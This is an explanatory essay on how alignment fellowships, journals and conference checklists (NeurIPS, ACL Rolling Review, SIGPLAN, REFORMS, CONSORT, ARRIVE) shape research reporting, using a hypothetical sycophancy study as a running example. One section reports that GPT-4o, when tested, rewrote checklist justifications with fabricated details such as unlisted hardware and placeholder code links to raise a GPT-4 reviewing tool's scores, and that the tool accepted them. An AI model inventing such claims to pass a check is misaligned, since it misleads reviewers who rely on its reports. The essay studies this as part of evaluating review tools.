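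A one-hour meeting for every forty hours of work can be enough for a mentor to catch a missing baseline, depending on what the fellow brings. One MATS mentor who works on AI control, the study of how to use untrustworthy AI systems safely, spends the hour going through the fellow's research log. The log should include all fifteen sycophancy wordings. A mentor who sees only a chart of the best wording knows no more about how it was found than a reader of the final post.

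Mentors may also want the project to succeed, especially when the idea was theirs. In the largest group of MATS mentors, which includes Anthropic staff, the researcher who pitches a project usually becomes its primary mentor. Fellows get about a week to try out projects before stating their preferences. This can keep them from spending a summer on a hopeless idea, but an idea that fails during that week may leave no public record.

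### What counts of papers can show

Programmes mostly describe their success in terms of papers and jobs. MATS reported in early 2026 that its fellows had co-authored more than 160 papers with over 7,800 citations. As of November 2025, Apart counted 485 sprint reports, as well as 22 peer-reviewed publications from 105 fellows (Apart Research, 2025). These numbers show that newcomers can finish research quickly and that other people read some of it.

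The figures depend heavily on what a programme counts. MATS found that 75% of scholars in its spring 2024 extension had published results in some form, including forum posts and code. Of those who published, 57% had work accepted at a conference or similar venue, or about 43% of all the scholars. Anthropic reported in an earlier call for applications that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers, and in its latest call that over 65% had published work. The latest figure covers more fellows, some of whom may still be writing, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the programme got worse.

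More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's programme, so up to about a third of them have not published work from it. Readers have lost little if these people ran out of time, but if their methods mostly failed, the published work makes alignment techniques look more successful than they are. Anthropic's figures don't separate the two cases.

Acceptance at a venue is some evidence of quality, though how much varies by venue. MacKinlay and Riedel write in *An Alignment Journal* that workshops filter poorly for quality, and that online work rarely gets deep expert review unless it becomes very popular. They are founding a rival venue, so they have an interest in saying this. Main conferences also miss errors, as ICLR did with the paper whose code cut its stories short. None of these output counts includes how many findings another team has reproduced or replicated.

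### The Alignment Journal

MacKinlay and Riedel's new venue, the Alignment Journal, is designed to give alignment research faster and more informative peer review. They plan to pay reviewers and credit them by name. Each accepted paper will carry an abstract written by its reviewers, explaining the paper's intended audience, contribution and caveats. The journal is also developing AI tools to flag checkable errors, compare reviewers' comments with the paper and warn authors of likely objections. The editors hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission.

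When the journal announced its first board of eight senior editors in 2026, it was inviting selected authors to submit papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. It had funding for its first year.

To prevent overclaiming, the journal says authors must make each caveat as prominent as its seriousness warrants, putting it in the abstract if necessary. The sycophancy trainee could not keep a title about "language models" and wait until the final paragraph to admit that the project tested only one. The journal strongly encourages authors to share code and data but does not strictly require it. Editors and reviewers should still consider how easy the work is to reproduce, and the reviewers' abstract should warn readers when materials are missing.

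When reviewers write the caveats, it is harder for authors to comply in form only, because they no longer decide alone which weaknesses to mention. But even a paid reviewer is unlikely to discover the other fourteen wordings if the trainee doesn't report them.

Most quick write-ups would not reach peer review at the journal. It is starting with foundational work, and its editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. They will reject benchmark papers without review, along with tests of what models can do or tend to do that offer no theoretical or conceptual advance. The sycophancy project would probably count as one of those tests. The scope includes rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in leading AI systems, so a much more ambitious version might qualify. Authors must also post a preprint on one of five named servers, and a LessWrong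 post alone would not count.

The journal welcomes negative results, including refutations of published work. But when a reader asked about replications of empirical studies, the founders said they had no plans to take them yet because they wanted to start with a tight, theoretical scope. They also gave low priority to accepting studies before the results exist. The journal might therefore publish a refutation of an earlier result, but a team that confirmed one, perhaps through the replication fellowship at Second Look Research, would probably have to publish elsewhere. If other venues did the same, the literature would record more failed replications than successful ones, and published findings would look less reliable than they are.

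The founders have promised to publish the journal's turnaround times, reviewer workload and author satisfaction. These figures would show whether the journal is faster than a conference and whether authors like it, but not whether its papers are more reliable.

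## What conference checklists ask and how authors answer

Most fellowships and forums let researchers decide what to disclose, but the large machine learning conferences make every author answer the same questions. Researchers have analysed thousands of the answers.

### The NeurIPS checklists

NeurIPS began with the Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist. Its creators proposed it in late 2018 because they kept finding the same gaps in published experiments, and they drew on a form that the journal *Nature* uses for the life sciences. According to Pineau and colleagues, authors in 2019 had to complete it twice, once with the submission and once with the final paper. They answered yes, no or not applicable to 17 items in three groups:

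- Models and algorithms (3 items): a clear description, an analysis of how much time, memory and data the algorithm needs, and a link to the code.
- Theoretical claims (3 items): a statement of the result, its assumptions and a complete proof.
- Figures and tables that present experiments (11 items): how the authors collected, excluded and divided the data, and where readers can download it; which hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) they considered and how they picked the best; how they ran the experiments, how many evaluation runs they did and on what computers; and how they defined their measures, averages and error bars.

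These items cover whether a paper includes certain information, not whether its baseline is fair or its conclusion follows from the results. Authors could therefore truthfully answer yes 17 times and still overclaim.

NeurIPS (2021) introduced the present form of its checklist after authors asked for more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. It added questions about ethics and social impact to those about reproducibility. The 2026 version has 16 questions. About half deal with matters such as ethics, licences and human participants, and the rest with claims, proofs and experiments.

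Two of the questions about evidence go beyond the 2019 list. Authors must say whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction match the paper's contributions and scope, and NeurIPS adds that claims should reflect how far the results are likely to generalize. Authors must also say whether the paper discusses its limitations, such as testing the approach on only a few datasets or with only a few runs.

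The form refers directly to abandoned work only once, in its guidance on computing resources. Authors should disclose whether the whole project used more computing than the reported experiments, perhaps because of preliminary or failed runs, but they don't have to say what failed.

### The NLP checklists

The main natural language processing (NLP) conferences started using the NLP Reproducibility Checklist in 2020, a year after Jesse Dodge and colleagues proposed it. NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist* for its 2021 conference has 18 items. Seven cover all experimental results, five cover results that involve several experiments, and six cover datasets.

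Some versions of this checklist came close to requiring the number that the sycophancy trainee left out. Four conferences used the checklist in 2020 and 2021, and all but NAACL asked for the number of hyperparameter trials. Two also asked for a measure of performance as a function of the number of trials, which would show readers how much a good score might be due to repeated attempts.

Papers for these conferences now go through a shared review system. ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist* combines the NLP list with the 2021 NeurIPS form and a third list on the responsible use of data. Its instructions on disclosing tuning are stricter than those of NeurIPS. Authors should report the results of their tuning experiments even if they stopped them early or did better with other settings. They should also make clear whether a reported figure is the best of several runs, an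 average or a single run.

### What happens to the answers

Both forms are compulsory, but authors may admit gaps. ACL Rolling Review has also decided to publish the answers for accepted papers and explained the change in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

| | NeurIPS 2026 | ACL Rolling Review |
|---|---|---|
| Must authors complete it? | Yes, or NeurIPS rejects the paper without review | Yes, as part of the submission form |
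| What must they add to an answer? | One or two sentences, even for "not applicable" | A section number for "yes"; a reason or the missing information for "no" |
| Do readers see the answers? | Yes, in the published paper | Yes, in an appendix, starting with EMNLP 2025 |
| Is "no" a reason for rejection? | Generally not, but it counts against a paper on claims, and on reproducibility if there are experiments | No |
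| Which answers can lead to rejection without review? | None named | Incorrect or misleading ones, or a systematic lack of section numbers and reasons |

The NeurIPS rules are less consistent than they appear in the table. On a separate guidelines page, NeurIPS calls the written explanation optional. In the template, the organisers say they will ask reviewers to treat the checklist as one factor in their evaluation, but in the NeurIPS (2026) handbook they tell reviewers to "feel free" to use it. "N/A" can mean that a question does not apply or that the information is not available, and without the explanation a reader can't tell which one the author means.

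In 2024, ICML, another large machine learning conference, turned the NeurIPS checklist into guidelines for authors to check their papers against, without collecting answers. This reduces paperwork, but readers have no answers to compare with the paper.

A "no" with an explanation can be more useful than a "yes". NeurIPS gives the example of authors who omit error bars because the extra runs would take too much compute. Readers then know both that the uncertainty is unknown and why. Under either set of rules, honest answers about a weak experiment are unlikely to count against an author, though reviewers may still reject the paper for the weakness.

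### How authors answered in 2019

Pineau and colleagues report that on the 2019 NeurIPS form, authors said they had clearly defined their measures or statistics in 87% of submissions, but called error bars not applicable in 36%. Therefore, in at least 23% of submissions, authors said they had clearly defined a measure or statistic but that error bars did not apply.

Theory papers explain only some of the "not applicable" answers. Only 9% of submissions listed theory as their main subject, and 89% reported that they described how they ran their experiments. Some authors may have had results that don't vary between runs. Others probably meant that they had not calculated error bars, or that people in their area usually don't. "No" would have been accurate in those cases, but "not applicable" let them avoid admitting a gap.

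Only 34% of reviewers said the checklist answers were useful for evaluating the submission. Those who found them useful gave submissions higher scores, which Pineau and colleagues take as a sign that the checklist helps both reviewers and authors. But reading a good, well-documented paper may also make a reviewer view the checklist more favorably.

The organisers acknowledged having no conclusive evidence that the checklist, or the rest of that year's reproducibility programme, had improved the papers. They also listed the accuracy of authors' answers as an open question. Authors used the checklist because they could not submit without it, but the 2019 data can't show whether it led any of them to run better experiments.

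### 10,405 NLP submissions

The largest study of checklist answers, *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023), covers EMNLP 2020 and the 2021 meetings of EMNLP, NAACL and ACL. It includes 10,405 of the 13,655 submissions, leaving out those withdrawn or rejected without review. Dodge had led the work that introduced the checklist, so the study was not an outside evaluation.

Across all items, 62.7% of the answers were yes. Only five items had fewer than half yeses. Two of these, the number of hyperparameter trials and the summary statistics or performance across trials, are among the information readers most need to judge a search. Some answers were not yes because the paper had nothing to tune, and authors answered "not applicable" to every hyperparameter question for about 22% of submissions.

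Papers with more yeses were more likely to be accepted. When Magnusson and colleagues grouped submissions by their number of yeses, that number accounted for about half of the variation in acceptance rates between groups (r² = 0.53). That figure applies to groups of papers, not to decisions on individual ones. On average, a yes to any one question went with an acceptance rate only 0.9 percentage points above the overall rate. The pattern may arise because careful researchers write better papers and also have more to report.

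The pattern did not hold for authors who answered yes to everything. There were 664 such submissions, about 6% of the total, and their acceptance rates were 3 to 10 percentage points below their conference's average. A few of these authors may have answered accurately, but that would require tuning settings, releasing code and collecting new data, among other things, and only about 44% of submissions collected new data. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that many authors rushed through a compulsory form. They also infer from the low acceptance rate that reviewers judged the papers themselves rather than rewarding yes answers.

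NAACL let authors leave items blank, and 89 submissions (7%) left the whole form empty. Their acceptance rate was 24 points below average. An empty form at least shows a lack of effort, but the 664 perfect forms can make the reporting look better than it is, and checking that requires reading the papers.

The 2019 NeurIPS data had shown a different relation between checklist answers and acceptance. On some questions about figures and tables, papers that answered "not applicable" were accepted more often than average. Pineau and colleagues could not explain this. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the NLP checklist suited the papers at its conferences better. In either field, the link between answers and acceptance may partly reflect which kinds of papers reviewers like.

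Reviewers rated the NLP form more favorably. At the two conferences that collected their opinions, 17% called it very useful, 60% somewhat useful and 23% not useful. These figures are only loosely comparable with the 34% at NeurIPS, because reviewers there could also say that they had not read the answers.

Some authors objected that the questions did not fit their work, for example because they had trained no models or had taken their settings from earlier papers. Submissions on linguistic theory and psycholinguistics answered "not applicable" to about a third of the items. Many quick alignment write-ups would have the same problem, since someone who prompts a company's model over the internet has no training runs to count and usually can't find out how many parameters it has.

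The items on new data fit alignment work better, since trainees often write their own test questions. Of the NLP submissions that collected data, 14% (about 650 papers) did not describe how. Nearly one in eleven of the submissions with new data neither described its collection nor made it available, which left reviewers with almost nothing to check. Of these, 29% were accepted.

### Whether reporting improved

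To see whether the checklist had changed reporting, Magnusson and colleagues compared accepted papers from the checklist years with pre-2020 figures from Dodge's team, who had searched 50 randomly chosen EMNLP 2018 papers by hand for ten kinds of information. The later papers appeared to report eight of the ten more often, including hyperparameters, summary statistics and the amount of computing used.

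The comparison probably exaggerates the gain, because Dodge's team counted only what they found in the papers, while the later figures are based on what authors claimed. Suppose half of papers report a piece of information, both before and after the checklist is introduced. A hand check of the earlier papers finds 50%. If one in five authors whose papers omit the information ticks yes anyway, from haste or optimism, the later figure is 60%, an apparent rise of ten points even though reporting has not changed.

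Errors of this size are plausible. In 2019, NeurIPS reviewers confirmed only about 72% of authors' claims that they had supplied code, and missing code is easier to spot than a missing detail about tuning.

Magnusson and colleagues also point out a bias in the other direction. The 2018 sample contained only papers with experimental results, while the later data include papers to which some items don't apply, which lowers the later share of yeses. The 2018 figures are also imprecise. If 25 of the 50 papers reported something, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. There was no comparison group of similar conferences without a checklist, so reporting might have improved by 2020 for other reasons.

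I would be more confident in the gain if someone had read a random sample of the later papers by the same method.

 A hand count of that kind would remove the largest bias, though it still could not show that the checklist caused the change.

The first improvement, whatever its size, did not continue. Across the four conferences, the answers to any one item differed by at most 6.6 points, apart from changes that probably came from edits to the form. Magnusson and colleagues conclude that reporting stagnated, although they had only about a year of data.

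Rewording a question had a much larger effect. EMNLP 2020 asked authors to report how performance varied with the number of trials. A year later, it accepted any summary statistics, such as a mean or error bars. The share of yes answers differed by 27 percentage points between the two years. A conference could therefore appear to improve its papers' reporting just by asking for less.

Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing the answers to make authors more accountable, and giving authors an extra week after the deadline to complete the form. The extra week might make the answers more accurate, but it comes too late for most authors to run a missing experiment. NeurIPS has also tried an automated helper, which *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) discusses.

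### Lists that test the claim

Two other lists deal more directly with whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The shorter one comes from SIGPLAN, an association of programming-language researchers. By 2017, its authors had noticed that leading conferences in their field regularly published papers with serious methodological flaws. Some of these conferences already had volunteers rerun authors' code, but Computer Architecture Today's *SIGPLAN Empirical Evaluation Checklist* explains that a rerun can only confirm the results. If a tool finds bugs in ten programs, running it again does not show that those ten resemble the programs other people write.

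The committee read a sample of recent papers from five conferences and listed the common faults on a single page. The checklist gives examples of faults in seven categories: claims, comparisons, choice of benchmarks, data analysis, metrics, experimental design and presentation. SIGPLAN objects to the claim "works for all Java" when researchers tested only part of the language. A paper that tests one language model but has "language models" in its title makes the same mistake. In another example, a system speeds up four programs by 4%, 6%, 7% and 49%. Researchers should not summarize this as "up to 49%", because the full results give a very different impression.

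Authors don't have to submit answers to the checklist in SIGPLAN's *Empirical Evaluation Guidelines*. The committee says that the list should support expert judgement, not replace it, and that a box can be partly filled. It also wants authors to state the limitations that matter. Some people think limitations sections are useless because authors mention trivial threats and ignore the real ones, and the committee accepts that this happens.

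Some researchers worried that reviewers would use the list to reject papers mechanically. Its authors reply that it may protect good papers, since a reviewer will find it harder to dismiss an evaluation that meets every item. They give no figures for either effect. There is also little evidence of the list's use. PLDI, a leading programming-languages conference, included the list in its advice to authors for 2019, and the committee heard anecdotes about supervisors using it to train graduate students. *How to benchmark* (2026) describes it as recommended reading for the volunteers who check submitted code.

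The longer list, *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell, Peng and colleagues, 2024), is for scientists who use machine learning to answer questions in other fields, such as which pregnancies will end early. It has 32 items in eight sections, which 19 researchers from several fields agreed on. Kapoor and colleagues argue that earlier machine learning checklists concentrated on problems in developing new methods, while scientific claims can fail in other ways.

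The first section of REFORMS covers study design and starts from the problem of researcher degrees of freedom. Authors have to state their design decisions precisely, including the quantity they want to estimate. Another section covers leakage, which occurs when information from the test data gets into a model's development and makes the model look better than it is. Authors must argue that their study avoids the main sources of leakage. In the last section, they state where their claims stop applying. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* explains that a correct accuracy figure is not enough because authors can still oversell where and when other people can use the model.

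Arvind Narayanan, one of the 19, told Princeton University that the aim was to "keep honest people honest". That is sensible for a list that relies on authors' own answers, which is better at helping trainees who have forgotten a baseline than at stopping anyone determined to hide one. REFORMS is based on expert consensus and a review of known errors, which is good evidence that the errors occur but does not show that completing 32 items prevents them.

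### The sycophancy project on paper

Suppose the sycophancy trainee answers every question truthfully but does no further experiments. The lists would expose different faults.

| Fault | NeurIPS 2026 | ACL Rolling Review | SIGPLAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourteen wordings missing from the report | Perhaps, under how the authors chose their settings | Yes, if wordings count as settings | Probably, under misleading summaries |
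| No simpler instruction for comparison | No question | No question | Yes, under suitable comparisons |
| One model, but a title about all of them | Yes, if the abstract or introduction repeats the claim | Partly, under limitations | Yes, under the scope of claims |
| No retest of the winning wording on new questions | Perhaps, under how the authors divided the data | Yes, if wordings count as settings | Yes, under testing on the data used for development |
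| A scoring program that may mistake politeness for flattery | No question | No question | Yes, under indirect measures |

The fifteen wordings are the hardest case because neither conference form mentions prompts. Someone who treats the wording as a hyperparameter would have to report all fifteen to ACL Rolling Review and label the ten-point drop as the largest, but someone who treats it as part of the method could describe the final wording, report a single run and sincerely answer yes. The NeurIPS form would disclose that the project used more compute than the paper reports, which hints at a search but doesn't show its size or results.

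Error bars would not reveal the search either. The trainee can truthfully report a 95% interval and explain that it reflects the random selection of questions, but the interval does not account for the search. NeurIPS now gives detailed guidance on calculating and describing error bars. The machine learning researcher Ben Recht calls this trend "statistics creep" and, in *Standard error of what now* (2025), dates its start to 2023, although authors were already asked about error bars in 2019. More detail of this kind would make the trainee's interval clearer but would not correct it for the search.

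Neither conference form would reveal the missing baseline, even if the trainee answered scrupulously. NeurIPS asks authors to provide scripts for their baselines, but no question covers whether they ran a suitable one. SIGPLAN's notes suggest that a crude comparison can be enough, such as comparing an elaborate bug-finding tool with random inputs. The simpler instruction that the trainee didn't test would serve the same purpose.

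REFORMS would have the trainee address the choice of wording, the reuse of questions and how far the result extends beyond one model. Many of its other items, such as those on preparing data and selecting a model's inputs, would not apply to a project that only sends prompts to an existing system, though explaining why could take the trainee an afternoon.

Checklists provide no information about projects that were never written up. NeurIPS now lets authors submit a paper as a negative result but expects the bar for such papers to be high, and an eight-week project that failed for unclear reasons would probably not meet it.

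LessWrong doesn't require any of these checklists, so the trainee would have to adopt one voluntarily, preferably early. SIGPLAN's checklist was inspired by the ones pilots complete before take-off, and ACL Rolling Review encourages authors to read its questions early in a project because it expects the questions to influence the research. A trainee who reads SIGPLAN's page in week one can still plan to compare against a plain instruction and hold back some questions for a final test. By week eight, there may only be time to acknowledge that both are missing.

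## Audits and trials of whether checklists work

Most of what is known about the NeurIPS and NLP checklists comes from authors' own answers, so a rise in the share of yes answers doesn't necessarily mean that papers improved. The answers also can't show what the same authors would have written without a checklist.

Other kinds of study can give better evidence. In an audit, someone other than the author compares the checklist answers with the paper or the code. This tests how far readers can trust a "yes", but not whether the checklist changed anything. A before-and-after comparison applies the same measure to papers, or patients, from before and after a checklist was introduced. It can detect a change, but something else that happened in the meantime might have caused it. A randomised trial assigns the checklist to manuscripts at random, so other influences should affect both groups about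 equally. Machine learning conferences have begun to run audits, but the trials described here come from medicine and animal research.

### The NeurIPS 2024 checklist assistant

*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that NeurIPS offered authors in 2024 to help with their checklist answers. The tool gave GPT-4 the paper and the author's answer and written justification for each of the 15 questions. GPT-4 commented on every answer and marked it as fine or in need of improvement. Only the authors saw the comments. The organisers announced the tool eight days before the abstract deadline, which left little time for new experiments.

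Taking part was voluntary. The organisers received 539 responses to a survey at registration and 234 submissions to the tool, covering 184 distinct papers. Only 63 people completed the survey afterwards. Of these, 70% found the tool useful and 70% planned to make changes because of it. The share who found it useful was about 20 percentage points lower than the share who had expected it to be.

Of the 52 responses that described problems, 20 were complaints that the tool was inaccurate and 14 that it was too strict. In one case GPT-4 treated a thought experiment as a real one and flagged the lack of details about the set-up. In another it misread the word "interpretability" as a sign that the study had human subjects. The tool also flagged too many answers to help an author find a wrong one. It marked at least 8 of the 15 answers as needing improvement in every submission, and 12 or more in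 over half of them.

When asked what they would change, 35 respondents gave specifics. The most common plan, with 14 mentions, was to write better justifications on the checklist itself. Six people planned to add details about experiments, data or computing, and two planned to correct a wrong answer.

Authors submitted 40 papers twice and changed at least one justification in 39 of them. In 35 of those 39, they changed more than 6 of the 15 justifications, and over half of the revised justifications at least doubled in length. The analysis compared the two versions of the checklist and did not measure changes in the research, so it is evidence that answers got longer but does not show whether the experiments improved. NeurIPS (2024) says it cannot attribute the changes to the tool, and Goldberg and colleagues recommend randomised experiments to test whether the tool caused them.

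They also tested whether authors could trick the tool. A second model, GPT-4o, had three attempts to rewrite the justifications in response to the tool's feedback, without changing the paper. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. The tool accepted some fabricated improvements, such as a description of hardware that appeared nowhere in the paper and a placeholder web address for the code.

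Newer models may share this weakness. In a bachelor's thesis, *Analysis of Results in the ML Research Field*, Opritoiu (2026) gave a recent Gemini model ten papers whose checklists contained false links to code. In eight cases the model quoted the checklist as evidence. Telling the model to check for itself did not stop it from consulting the checklist, but deleting the checklist from the file did. Ten papers are too few for a reliable error rate, but anyone who uses a model to check a write-up can easily delete the checklist first.

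### Comparing answers with papers and code

The clearest audit of completed checklists comes from medicine. CONSORT, first published in 1996, is a checklist for reporting randomised trials, with extra versions for special designs. In *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported...?*, Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018) randomly picked 12 published trials from three journals that require the checklist and publish it beside the paper. Six of the trials needed one of the special versions, and none had used it. For the other six, the team compared the checklist with the paper on six important items, and only one paper matched on all of them.

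One mismatch concerned how researchers hid upcoming treatment assignments so that nobody could steer a patient into a preferred group. The authors had marked this item as reported, but their paper said only that someone had picked a card blindly. With six papers, the true rate of full agreement could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly two-thirds. Still, all six had got past editors who had the checklist. Blanco and colleagues suspect that some authors misunderstand the items, and that a completed form may reassure editors enough that they don't check it against the paper.

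*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, a 2026 position paper, makes a similar complaint about machine learning. It argues that the NeurIPS form verifies intention rather than execution, and that someone who had invented their results could complete REFORMS just as easily. The NeurIPS form is no better at catching honest mistakes, which are probably the bigger worry with a trainee's post.

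*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes how the STAI-X conference went much further in 2026. Authors filled in a row for each figure and table in the main text, giving the script that produced it, the expected running time, how closely a rerun should match, and whether their materials could reproduce the result fully, partly or not at all. An AI agent then inspected the code and ran what it could. Human reviewers decided which problems to raise with the authors, and a paper with an unresolved problem could not appear in the proceedings.

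The audit covered 133 figures and tables in 36 accepted papers. The agent could not successfully check 85 of them, but it judged that the authors were not at fault in 68 of these cases. Restricted data or a very long running time can prevent a full check even when nobody has made a mistake. Three of the 48 successfully checked items still needed a clarification or repair. After human review, the conference raised 20 problems in ten papers, including missing code, crashes and differences between the code and the paper. Reviewers eventually closed all 20, although they never saw some of the results fully reproduced.

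More than a quarter of the accepted papers therefore had something to fix or explain, and their authors did so when asked. This is better evidence of changed behaviour than a longer justification on a form. However, the agent's requests depended partly on the authors' checklist answers. When Dong and colleagues reran it on the ten papers with blank checklists, it sometimes inspected different code and made different decisions about what to request. Declaring a limit can prevent a pointless request, but an author who declared too many limits might also avoid a fair request.

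Auditors make mistakes too. Dong and colleagues report that the organisers of a reproduction project at ICML 2026 said a paper's result was wrong, then withdrew the claim after finding that the two running times being compared were in different units.

None of these studies reports what share of "yes" answers on the NeurIPS checklist turns out to be false when someone reads the paper. That figure would show how far to trust the answers.

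### Trials of reporting checklists in medicine

CONSORT has the longest record of any of these lists. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, summarise a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. The review covered 50 evaluations of 16,604 trials. Its main comparison used 27 measures of how completely journals reported trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT did better than those that did not on 25 measures, and the difference was statistically significant at the 1% level on five. The share of papers that properly described how researchers hid upcoming assignments was about 1.8 times as high in endorsing journals.

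None of the 50 evaluations used random assignment. Journals that endorse CONSORT may have had better editors and more careful authors to begin with. "Endorsement" could also range from a sentence in the instructions for authors to a compulsory form, and the reviewers had too little information to tell which journals checked compliance. Three of the five reviewers had also led the development of CONSORT. The team's conclusions were fairly restrained. They wrote that endorsement "may benefit" reporting and that reporting remained inadequate even in endorsing journals.

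The best test of requiring a checklist without checking the answers is a trial of ARRIVE, a checklist for reporting experiments on live animals. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE* to two groups. For half, the journal emailed the authors that they had to complete the checklist, with page numbers, before review could go ahead. The other half went through the usual process. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the trial. Trained assessors, who did not know which group a manuscript belonged to, then scored the 672 that the journal accepted.

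No paper in either group met all 38 parts of the list. The median paper met 39.5% of the relevant parts with the request and 36.8% without. Only the description of how the animals lived improved significantly, with the share of papers including it rising from 52% to 74%. The median time a manuscript spent in the editorial office rose from six days to nine.

The improvement was in details that authors can add at the last minute. A researcher can look up the cages' lighting schedule after the experiment, but can't go back and keep the person measuring the results from knowing which animals got the drug. Authors could still have reported that they had not done this, but the share who reported whether they had done so barely changed, from 18.8% to 19.2%. Reporting of whether researchers had assigned animals at random did rise, from 29% to 42%, but Hair and colleagues had not planned to analyse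 that item separately and did not test it statistically, so the rise is something for another trial to test.

Nobody at the journal compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts. Manuscripts went to peer review even if their authors ignored the request twice, and 31 of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group had no checklist. Excluding these papers made little difference to the results. Hair and colleagues conclude that making a form "mandatory" without checking it has little or no effect. They contrast this with a study of ten *Nature* journals that introduced a different compulsory checklist at the first revision. Reporting at those journals improved more than at comparable journals.

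*Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of having someone check manuscripts for missing information, in a small trial at the medical journal *BMJ Open*. The trial included 24 manuscripts, all submitted with a CONSORT checklist. For 12 of them, a PhD student who specialised in reporting guidelines used the checklist to find the relevant passages, checked eight important items and listed what was missing, with examples of good reporting. The editor sent this list to the authors with the peer reviews.

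The revised manuscripts in the checked group adequately reported an average of 7.0 of the eight items, against 5.7 in the other group. After adjusting for how complete the manuscripts were at the start, the difference was 1.43 items (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58). Each check took 87 minutes on average. The journal rejected six of the manuscripts before revision, so a quarter of the scores were estimated by a formula. One enthusiastic specialist at one journal may also not be typical. But authors in both groups had filled in the form, so the form can't explain the difference.

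### A checklist that worked in eight hospitals

These trials measured how completely authors reported their work. Surgical checklists offer a harder test, because researchers can count complications and deaths.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) studied a 19-item World Health Organization checklist in eight hospitals around the world. Staff confirmed the items aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient left the operating room. Complications fell from 11.0% of patients to 7.0%, and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%. The share of patients for whom staff carried out all six safety measures tracked in the study rose from 34% to 57%.

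Hospitals around the world adopted the list, often because an authority told them to. In Ontario, the health ministry required hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after each hospital adopted one. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The results are consistent with a fall of up to about 20% in the odds of death, but not with the near-halving found in the first study.

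Most of the Ontario operations were minor enough for patients to go home the same day, whereas the first study had few such patients. This can't fully explain the different results, because deaths did not fall significantly among Ontario's inpatients either. The first study's estimate of the benefit may have been too high. The study had no comparison group, staff knew that researchers were watching, and the fall in deaths at its four sites in richer countries was small enough to be due to chance.

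The other possibility is that Ontario's hospitals did not really use the list, although they reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, in The Hospitalist, covers an editorial on the Ontario result by the Harvard researcher Lucian Leape. *Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter, Hawkins and colleagues, 2012) reports poor adherence to individual items at a children's hospital. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where the list was compulsory but staff fully completed it for only 39% of operations. Patients there did much better when staff had completed the list, though staff may have skipped it in emergencies, when patients were already more likely to die.

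The two programmes were also introduced differently. In the first study, each hospital had a local leader, feedback on its own weak points, training and a visit from the researchers. Nearly all the Ontario hospitals also ran a special programme or training, but the province did not standardise these or require team training.

### Who checks, when, and at what cost

| Checklist | Who checked the answers | When authors or staff used it | Consequence of a wrong answer | Result |
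|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2024 assistant | GPT-4, for the author only | Before submission | None from the tool | Longer answers |
| ARRIVE at *PLOS ONE* | Nobody | At submission | None | One of 38 parts improved |
| CONSORT at *BMJ Open*, with a specialist | A trained researcher | At submission, then during peer review | A specific request, sent with the editor's decision | About 1.4 more items out of eight |
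| STAI-X audit | An AI agent and human reviewers | After acceptance | No publication until reviewers closed the problem | 20 problems closed in ten papers |
| Surgical list, eight hospitals | The surgical team, aloud | During the operation | A colleague could object | Fewer complications and deaths, with no comparison group |
| Surgical list, Ontario | Each hospital reported its own use | During the operation | None apparent for a false tick | No clear change |

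Checking has the best evidence behind it. The *BMJ Open* trial comes close to isolating its effect, but authors received the specialist's requests with the editor's decision, which gave them another reason to comply. The trial can't show whether the same requests would have worked if they had come from someone with no role at the journal.

The evidence on timing is more indirect because none of these studies randomly varied when people used a list. A surgical team that reads its list before the incision can still give an antibiotic it forgot. Authors received the ARRIVE request when they could change only the text, and the one clear improvement was in what they reported.

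Ontario hospitals may have had an incentive to tick every box without reading the list, because a hospital that admitted to skipping it would have published a worse completion rate. A fellowship that published the share of its trainees who had completed a checklist would create the same incentive.

### What carries over to a post without reviewers

The ARRIVE result is discouraging for anyone hoping to improve quick write-ups by attaching a checklist. Authors submitting to *PLOS ONE* at least believed that an editor wanted the checklist, whereas nobody on LessWrong expects one. But the trial tested people who were required to fill it in. A trainee who chooses to use a checklist in week one may use it quite differently, and none of these studies measured voluntary use.

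If a post has no editor, two trainees could check each other's drafts. Even an eight-week project has room for 87 minutes each. They would probably do worse than the specialist at *BMJ Open*, who had two years' experience with reporting guidelines and an official manual that explained every CONSORT item with examples. Vague questions would make checking even harder. In the ARRIVE trial, trained assessors agreed no better than chance on whether a paper had specified the unit of analysis for at least one test, but almost always agreed on whether the title named the animal.

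For the sycophancy project, "Did you describe your prompts adequately?" would therefore be a poor checklist item. "How many wordings did you run?" is better, because a colleague can easily see whether the draft gives a number. Checking that the number is correct requires the research log, so a mentor who has the log is a better checker than any commenter on the finished post.

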